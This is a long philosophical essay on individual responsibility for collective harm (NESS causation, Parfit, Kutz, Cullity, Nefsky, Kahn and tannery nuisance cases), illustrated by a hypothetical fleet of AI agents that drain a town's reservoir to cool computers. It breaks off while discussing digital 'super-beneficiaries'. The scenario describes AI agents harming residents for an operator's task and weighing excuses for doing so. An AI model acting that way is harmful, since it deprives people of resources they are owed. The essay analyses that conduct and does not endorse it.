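Barry and Øverland think this position is powerful but point out a difficulty. Suppose Robinson could save himself by imposing a large burden on each of the 51. This seems permissible, though he couldn't impose so much on a bystander. But if Tom had no duty to bear any burden to avoid contributing to the drowning, it is hard to see why Robinson may make him bear a large one to avert it. Similarly, the residents could surely shut down all 10,000 agents to save their water, even if this ruined a valuable computation that each was running.

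### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The NESS test gives a different answer. Under this test, a condition causes a result if it is a *necessary element* of a *set* of actual earlier conditions that was *sufficient* for the result. The legal scholar Richard Wright set out the test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and Barry and Øverland quote his definition.

Here is how it works for one agent at the reservoir.

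1. Take this agent's diversion together with any 5,999 of the others.
2. These 6,000 diversions remove 60,000 litres, so the set is sufficient to trip the switch.
3. Without this agent's diversion, the set contains only 5,999 diversions, which remove 59,990 litres and don't trip the switch.
4. So this agent's diversion is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and it is a cause of the drought.

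The same is true of each of the 10,000 agents. The other 4,000 diversions don't change this, because the test requires only that an agent's diversion be a necessary part of *some* sufficient set. An agent that left its valve shut is not a cause, since the set may contain only things that happened.

The result depends on whether we count diversions or litres. Suppose one agent diverts 5 litres while every other agent diverts 10. Adding its 5 litres to 5,999 full diversions gives 59,995 litres, which falls short of 60,000, and 6,000 full diversions are enough without it. So it isn't a necessary element of any sufficient set of diversions, and it doesn't count as a cause, simply because it took less. The obvious repair is to count litres instead, since its 5 litres belong to some set of exactly 60,000.

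Wright thought that NESS captured the essence of causation. Barry and Øverland think it gives an extremely implausible account of contributing to harm. In their example, Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a shop window. Bill's rock breaks the glass, and Ben's then flies through the hole without touching anything. They argue that Ben's throw meets the NESS test, because it too would have been enough to break the window, but that Ben obviously didn't contribute to the breakage.

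A defender of the NESS test could reply that Ben's throw was sufficient only in combination with an intact window, and the window was already broken when his rock arrived. This reply seems fair, but it changes the verdict on the reservoir. If the switch trips at two in the morning, an agent that opens its valve at three acts too late, as Ben did. Whether each of the 10,000 agents is a cause then depends on when it acted.

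### The chance of being one of the 6,000

Barry and Øverland's own diagnosis starts from a detailed description of how the harm came about. Suppose it takes 40 loads of waste to flood Robinson's island. If the 51 people shovel one after another, the first 40 drown him and the last 11 contribute nothing. If they all shovel at the same moment, from the same distance, each contributes 40/51, or about 78 per cent, of their waste. Once we describe the death this closely, no one in either case is a mere overdeterminer.

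If the agents at the reservoir act in turn, only the first 6,000 of the 10,000 cause the drought. If they all open their valves at once, each contributes 6 of its 10 litres to the drought.

This shows who caused the drought after it has happened, but an agent deciding whether to divert may not know its place in the order. Barry and Øverland therefore base the constraint on risk. Its strength depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely the agent's act is to be among those that actually cause it. They count this probability even if the harm was certain to happen, whereas Kagan's argument uses the probability of making a difference to whether the harm occurs.

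The table applies the three tests to different numbers of diversions. For the last column, the agents act one at a time in an order none of them can predict.

| Agents that divert | Pump | But-for causes | NESS causes, on the simple reading | Each agent's chance of being among the first 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,999 | On | None, as there is no drought | None, as there is no drought | No drought |
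| 6,000 | Off | All | All | 100% |
| 6,001 | Off | None | All | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | Off | None | All | 60% |
| 60,000 | Off | None | All | 10% |

The last column has no sudden drop between 6,000 and 6,001, which is an advantage over the but-for test. But each agent's constraint still weakens as more agents join, so an operator could weaken it by sending ten times as many agents as it takes to trip the switch.

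Barry and Øverland think this constraint is weaker than the ordinary one against doing harm, even when the probability is high. They compare two cases. In the first, you pull the trigger of a gun aimed at Robinson that has 51 chambers and one bullet. In the second, you are one of 51 people who shovel waste when a single load is enough to drown him. Either way there is a 1 in 51 chance that you will kill him, but only pulling the trigger could affect whether he dies, and it seems much worse.

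So it is easier to justify Tom's shovelling if Robinson will drown anyway. He may do it if that is the only way to save someone else from drowning, which would not be permissible if Robinson would otherwise have lived. He is not permitted to do it just to help a friend tidy her garden, even if 15 loads would have been enough and his chance of being among the causes is fairly low. If he shovels to reach precious stones under his garden, he can't keep all the profit.

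By this reasoning, an agent that knows the pump will fail anyway could divert 10 litres to keep a digital mind from being destroyed, but not to make its computations slightly cheaper. Barry and Øverland don't discuss digital minds, and the first verdict assumes that destroying one is as serious as a death.

They also think that the people who actually caused the harm owe compensation. If nobody can tell who they were, everyone who took the risk should share the cost equally, other things being equal. A software-controlled reservoir would probably have a log showing which 6,000 diversions came first.

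### Three difficulties

*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) raises three objections to this account, all of which come from its reliance on causation.

One problem with a constraint against being among the causes of a harm is that it doesn't apply to people who know they won't be among them. Suppose 67 people buy chickens from Kagan's butcher, who orders more after every 25 sales. The constraint doesn't apply to the last 17 buyers if they know their place in the sequence. If only 24 people buy chickens, and they know this, it applies to none of them. Yet there seems to be something wrong with buying factory-farmed meat, or voting for evil politicians, even when you know you won't be among the causes.

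This is less troubling at the reservoir than it sounds. An agent that checks the log and sees that the switch has already tripped takes no water that any resident could have drunk that day. It has this excuse only because 6,000 agents without it have already taken water. If every agent waited until it had the excuse, the switch would never trip. The but-for test is far more dangerous because it excuses all 10,000 agents at once.

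The second objection is that benefits outweigh the constraint too easily. If an act is very unlikely to be among the causes of a harm, a modest benefit may justify it. This is a serious problem for climate change, where the number of people who emit may greatly exceed the number needed to cause a given harm. It is less serious when 10,000 agents divert and 6,000 are enough, because a 60 per cent chance of helping to cut off a whole town is hard to outweigh. But if the operator sends 600,000 agents, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the problem is serious again.

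The third objection is that even if the set that causes the harm acts wrongly, it doesn't follow that each member does. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would have been, Tom doesn't harm Robinson by belonging to the set. One could reply that Robinson might have died a few minutes later without Tom's waste, but such differences can be tiny. *Individual contributions to collective harm* gives the example of Mary, who goes for joyrides in a gas-guzzling SUV. If her emissions worsen a drought at all, they make countless people thirstier by an amount that may be too small to matter.

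Crowe puts more weight on such differences. When neighbours fill a swimming pool with buckets, each bucket makes it fill a little sooner, and he notes that small differences in timing can be critical for the most vulnerable people. The difference in timing isn't critical at the reservoir. Suppose all 10,000 valves open together and each lets out a litre a minute, so that the switch trips after six minutes. If one agent had held back, the switch would have tripped about four hundredths of a second later, in the middle of the night, and the residents would still have woken up to dry taps.

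So if it is wrong to be among the causes, the reason can't be the difference this makes to the details. David's case suggests that the wrong need not depend on such a difference, because if he shares responsibility for the death, that isn't because his bullet altered its timing. Torpman (2024) defends a view of this kind in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*. He argues that people can have a reason to avoid contributing causally to harm, even if their act makes no difference to the outcome, because of what they would be responsible for.

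This leaves open how much a contribution matters when it is one of thousands. Barry and Øverland doubt that the number of contributors matters in itself. If it took all 51 people to drown Robinson, and they all knew it, each might be as much to blame as someone who drowned him alone, because each could have saved him by refraining. That is plausible, but the reason doesn't apply to overdetermined cases. When 10,000 agents divert and 6,000 are enough, no single agent could have saved the town by refraining. Barry and Øverland need another argument that being one of 6,000 causes is as bad as being the only one.

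### Is the harm essential to the act?

Budolfson doubts that ordinary constraints against harming cover a shopper whose purchase makes no difference, partly because he blames the cruelty of factory farms mainly on producers and government policy. He points out that people in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, but farms there generally treat animals less cruelly. He adds that if a purchase doesn't change how many animals a company raises, by the same reasoning it doesn't change the company's profits, so a constraint against benefiting people who do harm doesn't cover the shopper either.

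He also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If you are caught in a stampede, it would be best if everyone stopped, but if you alone stop, the crowd will trample you and nobody will be any safer. Barry and Øverland discuss a related problem with this approach, quoting Parfit's point that I can rationally will that everyone refrains from contributing whenever they know that their contribution would make no difference. Agents at the reservoir could likewise endorse the rule "divert only when it makes no difference".

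Budolfson proposes that the reason against an act gets stronger the more essential the unjust harm or violation of basic rights behind it is to the act. A can of vegetables may involve a surprising amount of harm from fertiliser and petroleum. But a simple change in regulations could remove most of it without changing the vegetables, so the harm is inessential and the reason against eating them is weak. Suppose, by contrast, that the makers of a skin cream kill innocent people to extract an ingredient, and that one victim yields enough for about 100,000 bottles. Another cream has the same total harm behind it, but only because of misconduct by the maker's suppliers and the oil companies that fuel its transport. Even if your purchase affects nobody, using the first cream seems clearly worse.

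Budolfson measures how essential a harm is to an act by how different the world would have to be for the act to succeed without the harm. How essential a harm is can change over time. He considers medical knowledge that Nazi doctors gained from experiments on prisoners, and supposes that in 1942 there was no other feasible way to get it. In that case, there were strong reasons against using it in 1942. If researchers could now easily get the same knowledge by acceptable means, there are no longer strong reasons against using it, even though it originally came from those experiments.

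This proposal works badly for the agents that open the valves. Suppose the cooling system could run just as well on seawater if somebody connected a different pipe. Then the residents' loss of water is highly inessential to cooling the computers. If that weakened the reason against diverting the water, having an easy alternative would give an agent a better excuse for taking it, which can't be right. One could avoid this by describing the act as taking the residents' water, since that essentially involves violating their rights. But then the verdict depends on which description we choose.

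Budolfson designed the proposal for harms that other people do in the background, and it works better for those cases. Budolfson holds that the essential parts of a production scheme count heavily in deciding how closely the harm is tied to the product. Someone who uses a service that runs on the cooled computers is like the buyer of the vegetables if seawater could easily cool the computers instead, but more like the buyer of the skin cream if the operator's whole business plan depends on taking water from towns.

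### Forty tanneries on one creek

Courts have long dealt with harm from many small contributors. John Warren owned a house and meat market in Johnstown, New York, on a canal fed by Cayadutta Creek. He sued forty defendants, most of them tanners and leather makers, for discharging their waste into the creek. He alleged that the smell filled his house and that his land would become worthless if they continued. But he conceded that if any one of them had been the only polluter, the damage would have been nominal. He asked for $1,000 and an injunction ordering them to stop.

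The defendants filed a demurrer, a plea that the case should fail even if everything Warren alleged was true. They argued that he couldn't sue them together because they hadn't acted together. The trial court rejected the plea, and so did the state's Appellate Division. Houghton (1905), in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, wrote for that court that although the acts were independent, there was "co-operation in fact in the production of the nuisance".

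The defendants lost again in New York's highest court. Bartlett (1906), in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, relied on an English judge's remark about a right of way. One wheelbarrow left on the path may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred may block it. The person entitled to use the path can then stop everyone who left one, and none of them can defend himself by saying that his own wheelbarrow does no damage. The defendants objected that the remark hadn't been necessary to the English decision, but Bartlett replied that it stated the law correctly.

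In one of the cases he cites, *Hillman v. Newington*, several people in California each took water from a creek, and together they left the plaintiff with less than he had a right to. The court observed that if the plaintiff had owned all the water, anyone who took any of it would have been liable. Since he owned only a fixed amount, it was possible that no diverter had wronged him individually, and the court treated them as acting jointly. In the original reservoir case the residents own all the water, so by this reasoning every agent is liable for its own 10 litres. In the float-switch version, if the residents are entitled only to their 10 litres each, the agents wrong them only together.

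Each tanner could argue that his waste would have done no real damage *on its own*. Each agent at the float switch can argue this too, but it can also argue that the damage would have been the same *without it*. The court didn't have to answer this second argument, because Warren's complaint didn't allege that the creek would have been just as foul if one tannery had closed.

Still, its solution seems to work for both. An order against one agent, or even 4,000, would not help the residents, but an order against all 10,000 would restore their water. By putting all the defendants in one case, a court can apply the but-for test to their combined actions, which clearly caused the drought.

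Courts were more cautious about awarding damages. Bartlett left open whether Warren could have sued the defendants together for damages alone. In *Chipman v. Palmer*, an earlier New York case about boarding houses that emptied their sewage into a stream, the court refused to make one of them pay for all the damage. A Minnesota court held that a landowner flooded by several people acting independently could recover from each only in proportion to their contribution. The plaintiff in *Hillman* won only one dollar, and a later California decision confirmed that independent diverters could be ordered to stop but not sued jointly for damages.

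### Legal liability and moral wrong

These decisions don't show that each tanner acted wrongly. In *Warren*, the appeal courts decided only that the case could go ahead against all forty defendants together, before anyone had proved anything. This was practical, since Warren might otherwise have had to bring many separate lawsuits. An injunction also applies to future conduct, so a court can order someone to stop doing something that was blameless when they started.

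A lack of legal liability doesn't show that someone is innocent. Barry and Øverland note that the law does not hold some people liable for a harm when something else, such as a natural event, was also enough to cause it. But if David's bullet and a falling tree hit his enemy at the same moment, and either alone would have killed him, David is surely no better morally than if the other killer had been a person.

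Barry and Øverland also think the law could make people pay for harms they didn't cause. They see good reasons to charge both Bill and Ben for the broken window, but say that to do this we should change the conditions for liability instead of pretending that Ben helped break the glass. Likewise, dividing the cost of a harm in proportion to each person's contribution may be fair, but it doesn't show that each person did that fraction of the harm.

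We may learn more about morality from the injunctions than from the damages. If it is right to force each tanner to stop, even though this burdens him, then he probably ought to have been willing to bear some of that burden without being forced. Barry and Øverland used this argument against the sceptic, and it applies equally to the agents. It doesn't establish how serious the wrong is, since we may think an order is justified because it burdens each agent very little and saves a town.

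A court would presumably direct its order to the people or companies that run the agents. If 10,000 owners each ran one agent, each owner could make both pleas, and the court would need something like the rule in *Warren*. If a single operator ran all of them, neither plea would help it, because its diversions alone would be enough to cause the drought, and without them the residents would have had their water.

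## Is taking part in a harmful group enough to make an act wrong?

The New York courts looked at what the forty tanners did together, and Parfit wanted to judge individual acts in a similar way. Under his principle C7, a diversion that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of 10,000 diversions that together leave the town without water.

Parfit still had to say which acts belong to the set. Nefsky points out that an agent can deny that its diversion belongs if the residents would have been just as thirsty if it had not diverted its 10 litres. The set mustn't be too large either. The 10,000 diversions and a dog barking in the street together leave the residents without water, but the barking has nothing to do with it. Petersson notes that anyone who thinks mere participation matters needs some feature, other than the size of an act's contribution, that places it in the set.

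Under Parfit's rule, the people who together do harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This excludes the dog. But in the float-switch version of the reservoir case, at least 4,001 of the 10,000 agents would have had to hold back to keep the pump running. Any 4,001 would have been enough, so the rule gives no reason to blame one such group instead of another.

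It works even less well in the original reservoir case. If one diversion more or less never makes any resident better or worse off, there can't be a smallest group whose restraint would have helped, because we could always remove one more member. Gruzalski and Otsuka, whom Spiekermann cites, objected that Parfit couldn't consistently claim both that such a group exists and that a single act makes no difference. In 1986 Parfit admitted that his further principles did not cover the acts he wanted to condemn. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that he now believed "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do.

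Spiekermann tries to keep the idea behind C7 with a different test. Suppose again that 100 millilitres is the smallest loss a resident can notice, so that it takes 100 diversions to make a noticeable difference. On his view, a diversion adds to expected harm if there is some chance that the 99 other agents in such a set will all divert and some chance that none of them will. If everyone else's choice is already fixed, the diversion adds nothing. He imagines a torturer who arrives at work to find that the other 999 have already pushed their buttons, and thinks the last push is permissible. So for Spiekermann, belonging to a harmful set makes an act wrong only if the set can still make a difference.

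### Intending to do one's part

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of *Complicity*, Kutz (2010) uses people's intentions to decide who belongs to a group. People take part in a collective action if they act with a participatory intention, an intention to do their part in a collective project. Suppose we are building a sandcastle. If you fill a bucket with water to wet the sand, you are taking part, but if you fill it to pour over my head, you aren't. Some philosophers also require members to know about each other's intentions or respond to them, but Kutz requires only that their ideas of the project overlap enough.

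Anyone who takes part is an inclusive author of the action, meaning they can truthfully say "we did it". Kutz thinks inclusive authors are accountable for the action and its consequences, intended or not, even if they made no difference individually. Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that this conflicts with two principles. The first is that I am accountable for a harm only if my actions made a difference to whether it happened. The second is that I am accountable only for events I control.

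About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which Kutz considers inhumane and strategically worthless. No ordinary crew member made a difference to the result, but Kutz holds each of them accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in the bombing that caused it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on his book, suggests that nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide, but that they have a connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. It suggests they should feel regret, examine their own conduct, and perhaps support peace with post-war Germany. On this view, there is something wrong with an airman who doesn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number killed.

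Someone can be accountable in this sense without having acted wrongly. Kutz imagines that you and I are having a picnic. While I fetch the drinks from the car, you spread the blanket over a flower bed and ruin the flowers. I did nothing wrong, but it was our picnic, so I owe the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or a share of the cost. An agent in a fleet might likewise owe the residents something even if it did nothing wrong.

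Nefsky suggests a reply for Kutz. I had no reason to expect you to ruin the flowers, but a torturer knows that the project he joins is harmful. So perhaps it is wrong to become an inclusive author of a harm you can foresee, even if your act adds nothing to it. She expects people to disagree about this. The torturer can also foresee that joining won't worsen the victim's pain, so it is unclear why joining should make him more than faultlessly accountable. He might refuse because he doesn't want to owe the victim an apology, but that reason concerns him rather than the victim's pain.

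### Gangs, lifeboats and mobs

*Acts, Omissions, Emissions* (Cullity 2015) gives a better explanation of why joining in can be wrong. In one example, a gang drags someone into a building to assault him, and you agree to guard the door and shout if the police arrive. No police arrive, and if you had refused, someone else would have taken your place. The victim can still ask why you joined the assault on him. Cullity thinks your conduct is wrong because you have no adequate answer.

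Even if you want only the pay and don't care whether the victim gets hurt, you have joined the attack because you adjust what you do to support the gang's aim. You will shout loudly enough for the others to hear, and you will move if they tell you to guard a different door. If the gang had instead secretly wired your phone to a bomb, making a call would be part of their attack, but you would not have joined it.

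Cullity calls arguments of this kind participatory derivations. They derive the wrongness of my act from what we ought or ought not to do together, whatever effects my own act has. The gang case is a negative derivation, because I join in something we ought not to be doing. A group can do wrong without aiming at harm, as when business partners carelessly discharge toxic waste into a town's water supply. The group also needn't be organised. Someone who goes into town to join a riot has aligned himself with the destruction even if he only runs around sharing the excitement, whereas someone who gets caught up in it by accident has not.

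In a positive derivation, I fail to join in something we ought to be doing. Eight people on a beach could save a drowning man by rowing out in a lifeboat. If I leave the other seven to do it, I act wrongly even if they save him without me. Either I don't care whether he lives, or I am unfairly leaving the work to them. Adding people doesn't seem to reduce what each must be willing to do. If a lone swimmer should swim as far as he safely can to save someone, then twenty people swimming in relays should each be willing to do the same. But if nobody else is rowing, I don't have to get into the lifeboat, because alone I could only row in a circle.

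Cullity doubts that either kind of derivation shows that individuals act wrongly by emitting carbon. Drivers aren't a gang or a business, and they don't cheer for climate change as a rioter cheers for destruction. There is also no effective worldwide effort that they are failing to join. He thinks the strongest argument appeals to the smaller group of people who live carbon-neutral lives, which drivers could join and whose combined restraint probably saves some vulnerable people. But he can't show that this argument succeeds, because he doesn't know how to weigh the good the group does against the burden on each member and the remoteness of the group's effect on the harm.

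### Harms that nobody intends together

Kutz calls harms like climate change unstructured, because they result from many people's actions without any joint project. If each agent at the reservoir diverts water for reasons of its own, none has a participatory intention, so his account doesn't make any of them accountable.

One response is to replace the intention with knowledge. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they succeed in contributing causally. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, develops a similar view from the work of Elizabeth Cripps. Cripps thinks that people who have never organised can be collectively responsible for a serious harm if they meet three conditions:

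1. Their acts together cause the harm, and they knew or should have foreseen that this would happen.
2. They knew or should have foreseen that enough others were in a similar position for the harm to occur.
3. Each could have avoided contributing at less than comparable cost.

Cripps also answers the question of who belongs to the group, which troubled Parfit. You belong if you contribute more than the amount that would be harmless if everyone contributed it. Suppose the town could manage comfortably on 9 litres per resident. Each of the 10,000 agents could then take 1 litre without anyone suffering, so an agent that takes 10 litres belongs to the harmful group, but one that takes 1 litre doesn't.

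Placani illustrates the resulting duty with ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. Without their knowledge, the straps are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. Each strap adds too little weight for anyone to notice. Once the passengers realise this, surely each should let go. Placani thinks the same would be true of a billion passengers, because each new one would be related to the harm in the same way as the first ten. Cripps believes that members of a harmful group should mainly work to organise a collective solution. Placani replies that their first duty is to leave the group by no longer contributing.

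The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because letting go might help. The other passengers have also seen what is happening, and if they all let go, the victim survives. Suppose instead that everyone else has fainted with their hands locked around the straps, and you know that letting go won't loosen the rope enough to help the victim. Holding on for comfort would still be callous, but it is harder to explain how letting go would serve the victim. Cullity thinks someone needs to explain why knowingly doing the same kind of thing as many others would be enough to make an act wrong. He can explain why littering is wrong without that principle, because many people already keep the place clean and each of us ought to play our part.

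### Does taking part require being useful?

Nefsky doubts that an act with no effect on the outcome counts as taking part. She imagines a group pushing a car up a hill, one of whom, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. If he pushes as hard as he can, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. It makes little sense to call pushing his fair share of the work. If he could do something useful instead, perhaps he should.

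She thinks the torturers are like Small. Suppose one of them turns the dial for fifty dollars, after working out that this won't make the victim's pain any worse. This torturer is probably trying to earn fifty dollars without hurting anyone, not to do her part in a torture.

Kutz sometimes allows that people can do their part without helping, for instance by expressing their membership of a group. Nefsky replies that this can't explain why you should do one particular thing rather than another. If you pour your pint into the cart for the thirsty men only to show solidarity, wearing a T-shirt in support of the project would do as well. If you do it only so that you have no more water than the other donors, you could pour the pint onto the ground.

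She thinks other moral theories face the same difficulty. A virtuous person doesn't waste water, so would add a pint only if it could help. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means seems to condemn turning the dial only if the turn affects the victim.

This objection doesn't defeat Cullity's example of the guard, but perhaps only because the guard is useful. The gang needed somebody at the door, even though another person would have done the job. If the gang had posted him at a bricked-up door, and he knew nobody could come through it, it would be much less clear that he had joined the assault.

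The agents at the reservoir are more like the guard than like the torturers. The torturers' only shared project is to cause pain, and one turn of the dial doesn't noticeably advance it. But if the agents' shared project is to supply the cooling system, each agent clearly does its part by delivering 10 of the 100,000 litres, which the system would otherwise lack. The residents' thirst is then a foreseeable consequence of the project, like the poisoning in the business case. None of these authors considers a shared project run by AI agents, but their accounts seem to fit this case better than they fit the torturers.

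Nefsky could still object that taking the 10 litres is superfluous in causing the residents' thirst, so their thirst gives the agent no reason not to take them. But the residents can ask why the agent joined a project that it knew would take all their water, and the agent can't answer by saying that its own share was only 10 litres.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky doesn't conclude that small acts are pointless. She thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. In 2017 she proposed a principle based on this idea, which Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, discusses. Applied to the reservoir, it gives an agent a reason to hold back if two things are true:

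1. Its diversion could be part of what causes the drought.
2. It is still possible that the drought won't happen, partly because of a lack of diversions.

This can give an agent a reason when expected harm doesn't. Suppose an agent at the float switch knows that either 3,000 or 9,000 others will divert, but not which. The switch trips after 6,000 diversions, so one more can't change whether it trips, and the expected harm of diverting is zero. But the outcome is still open, and if the town keeps its water, it will be because thousands of agents held back. On Nefsky's view, the agent has a reason to be one of them.

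The principle no longer applies once the outcome is settled, so it gives an agent no reason to refrain if the agent knows for certain that 9,999 others will divert. But on Cullity's account, that agent may still act wrongly by joining the others' project. The two ideas work well together because each covers cases the other misses.

Kahn defends a duty of restraint based on Nefsky's principle. She prefers it to Parfit's rule about the smallest group, even though his requires fewer people to give something up. In her example, twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they make a gas that kills six people. By Parfit's rule, only the twenty who released A did wrong. Kahn objects that this is unfair, since those who released B and C were connected to the deaths in a very similar way. The rule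 is also unreliable, because the six people die if even one of the twenty disobeys. At the float switch, a rule that required exactly 4,001 agents to hold back would fail if one of them refused. If all 10,000 have the duty, the town keeps its water even if 5,999 ignore it.

This argument is about which rules people could reasonably reject, given that not everyone will comply. It doesn't show that anyone who breaks the better rule causes harm. The rule is also demanding, because it restricts everyone when restricting fewer people might be enough. Kahn would allow exceptions for people with a strong reason, as long as there aren't so many exceptions that the harm occurs anyway. For example, disabled people might still drive in a city centre closed to petrol and diesel cars. A diversion that keeps a digital mind in existence could perhaps be another exception.

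### Organising instead of holding back

Kahn thinks restraint is mainly a stopgap. She argues that people whose acts would otherwise add up to a serious harm should work together to set up or reform institutions that prevent it. A government can divide the burden more fairly and efficiently than people acting alone. It can also tell everyone which of several possible rules to follow, and people are more willing to comply if they expect others to.

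Kahn's *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* presents this duty as a way to avoid contributing to harm, not only as a way to do good. Farmers who graze sheep on common land may together ruin it, but they need the land to feed and clothe their families. It would be unreasonable to tell any one farmer to remove all his sheep, especially since this would probably not save the land. But he can be expected to help set up a grazing agreement, just as someone who puts on a firework display should take precautions. This duty is more demanding for the farmers than for bystanders, because the farmers would otherwise do the damage.

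AI agents that serve digital minds might be in a similar position to these farmers if the minds need cooling water to survive. It might be unreasonable to require the agents to take no water, but reasonable to require them to ask the waterworks for a limit and keep to it. One objection is that getting a limit takes time, and the town may run out of water first. Kahn accepts this, and says that the duty of restraint applies until a collective solution is in place.

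AI agents also pose a danger that farmers don't, because ten thousand agents that can organise to protect a reservoir can also organise to drain it. Kahn stresses accountability and the balance of powers when people set up institutions, and both seem more important for AI agents. It would be safer for agents to bring the problem to the people who run the waterworks than to govern the reservoir themselves.

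### Three fleets

How these accounts apply to the reservoir depends on how the agents came to act. In the first fleet, an orchestrator, a program that directs other agents, tells every agent the shared target and assigns each one a valve. In the second, nobody is in charge, but the agents message each other, and some join in when they see others diverting water to the cooling system. In the third, the agents never interact, and each diverts water for its own task, knowing roughly how many others are doing the same.

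| Account | One orchestrator | Agents that message and join in | Agents that never interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz: is the agent accountable for the drought? | Yes, if it intends to do its part | Yes, if it joins the project | No |
| Cullity: is it wrong to join in? | Yes, as with the gang or the business | Yes, if it aligns itself with the project | There is nothing to join |
| Nefsky: is there a reason to hold back? | Yes, while the outcome is open | Yes, while the outcome is open | Yes, while the outcome is open |
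| Kahn: are there duties of restraint and organising? | Her account leaves out coordinated harm | Yes, as far as the agents act separately | Yes |

In the first fleet, whether an agent has joined the attack on the town's water depends largely on what the orchestrator tells it. An agent that knows only that it should open valve 312 is part of the attack but hasn't joined it, like the person whose phone the gang wired to a bomb. An operator could exploit this by telling each agent as little as possible, but would then be fully responsible for a plan that only the operator understood.

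Pauer-Studer argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that people can be complicit even without a participatory intention, because their professional role depends on the principles that make up an organisation. An AI agent whose only role is to move water for an operator that drains towns' water supplies might be complicit in this way, if its role can be compared to a profession.

The second fleet will usually be a mixture. Agents that adjust to one another, such as by covering for a jammed valve, are like the gang. Those that read the messages and open their valves in support are more like the rioters. An agent that sees the messages but diverts water only for its own unrelated task hasn't joined anything, though it may have other reasons to hold back. Agents that can talk to each other may still behave differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief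 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that some agents in a group took part in a joint project while others did not.

Being able to send messages also makes an agent responsible for more. Cullity says that if the eight people on the beach fail to launch the lifeboat because they never speak to each other, they haven't acted together, but anyone who could have got them to cooperate has acted wrongly. An agent in the second fleet that says nothing while the project grows is in a similar position.

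In the third fleet, taking part can't be what makes a diversion wrong, because there is nothing to take part in. The agents still have Nefsky's reason to hold back as long as the drought isn't certain. Kahn's duties apply too, but she sets aside cases where each act is already wrong, because we can simply expect people to stop. These include cases such as hunting a species to extinction, if each killing is wrong in itself. Each diversion is already a small wrong, because the residents own the water. Her account is more useful where each agent has permission to draw a little and nobody has checked what happens if they all do.

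Agents that can't communicate can still work out what they should do together. Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, include a paper by Vuko Andrić that sets out four views of how an unorganised group's duty might rest on its members' duties. The members might have to:

- organise the group so that it can act;
- work out the best joint solution and deduce their own part in it;
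- be ready to do their part if they are sure enough that others will;
- care enough about what is at stake to notice what would help and be moved by it.

The second and fourth are possible without messages. If the town can spare 10,000 litres, an agent that reasons in the second way will take 1 litre. Andrić points out that such accounts risk circularity, since the members' duties can't rest on the group's duty if the group's duty rests on theirs. The agents could avoid this by starting from the residents' need for water instead of from the fleet's duty.

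### Can an AI agent intend to take part?

The verdicts on the first two fleets assume that an AI agent can have a participatory intention. According to Kutz, such an intention needn't appear in someone's deliberation and can be implicit in how they behave. Cullity describes the guard in terms of what he would do if the police arrived or the gang moved him to another door. Neither author discusses AI, but descriptions like these don't depend on whether the agent has feelings. They also suggest some tests for an agent at the reservoir:

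- Jam its valve. An agent that is doing its part in the project should report the problem or find another way to deliver its water.
- Close another agent's valve. It should try to make up the shortfall if it can.
- Tell it that the cooling system is full. It should stop, even if its instructions were only to open the valve.
- Call off the project but keep rewarding it for every litre it moves. If it carries on, it was probably working for the reward, like the torturer who wanted fifty dollars.

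The last test separates an agent that cares about the project from one that doesn't, but not caring isn't much of an excuse. The guard also wanted only the money, and he still joined the assault. The first three tests are more important because what he would do to support the gang matters more than why he would do it.

The agent's account of its reasons is weaker evidence. An agent may write that it is "helping the fleet" when it is only copying the phrase from its instructions, or it may never mention the fleet while reliably covering for the others. Its written reasons would be more convincing if they changed along with its behaviour when someone changed the goal.

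An agent that passes these tests has joined in, but it might not be to blame. Cullity notes that someone who guards the door under duress is part of the gang but may have an excuse. It is unclear whether training an agent to obey an orchestrator is like duress, since a trained agent may have no wish to do otherwise.

In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson adds that blame is out of place if someone lacks the capacities needed to care about what is at stake. He defines caring about something as being disposed to notice what affects how well it goes and to use one's resources to promote it. An AI agent could in principle meet this definition, and we could look for evidence that it does. Suppose an agent tracks the temperature of the cooling system to a tenth of a degree but never checks whether the town's taps are running. It may be unable to care about the residents, in which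 case the blame lies with the people who built or ran it, or it may be able to care but not do so. If the same agent notices and prevents water shortages on other jobs, it is more likely that it can care about the residents but doesn't.

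## What if digital minds gain more than humans lose?

An agent could defend a diversion by arguing that the digital minds gain more from the water than the residents lose. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used this kind of trade to object to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. He imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. He wrote that utilitarianism seems to require that we "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

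Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could one day build such beings. They prefer the name "super-beneficiary" because "monster" is insulting to someone whose life could go extraordinarily well.

### How a digital mind could get more from a litre

Besides fast copying and low living costs, Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways a digital mind might turn resources into well-being more efficiently than a human.

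- **Speed.** Fast hardware could run a mind thousands of times faster than a human brain, so it could live through thousands of years in one calendar year.
- **Pleasure.** Boredom and tolerance wear down human enjoyment, and designers could leave them out. They might also make pleasure more intense. Humans probably evolved worse pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end all chance of having children, while no single meal matters that much.
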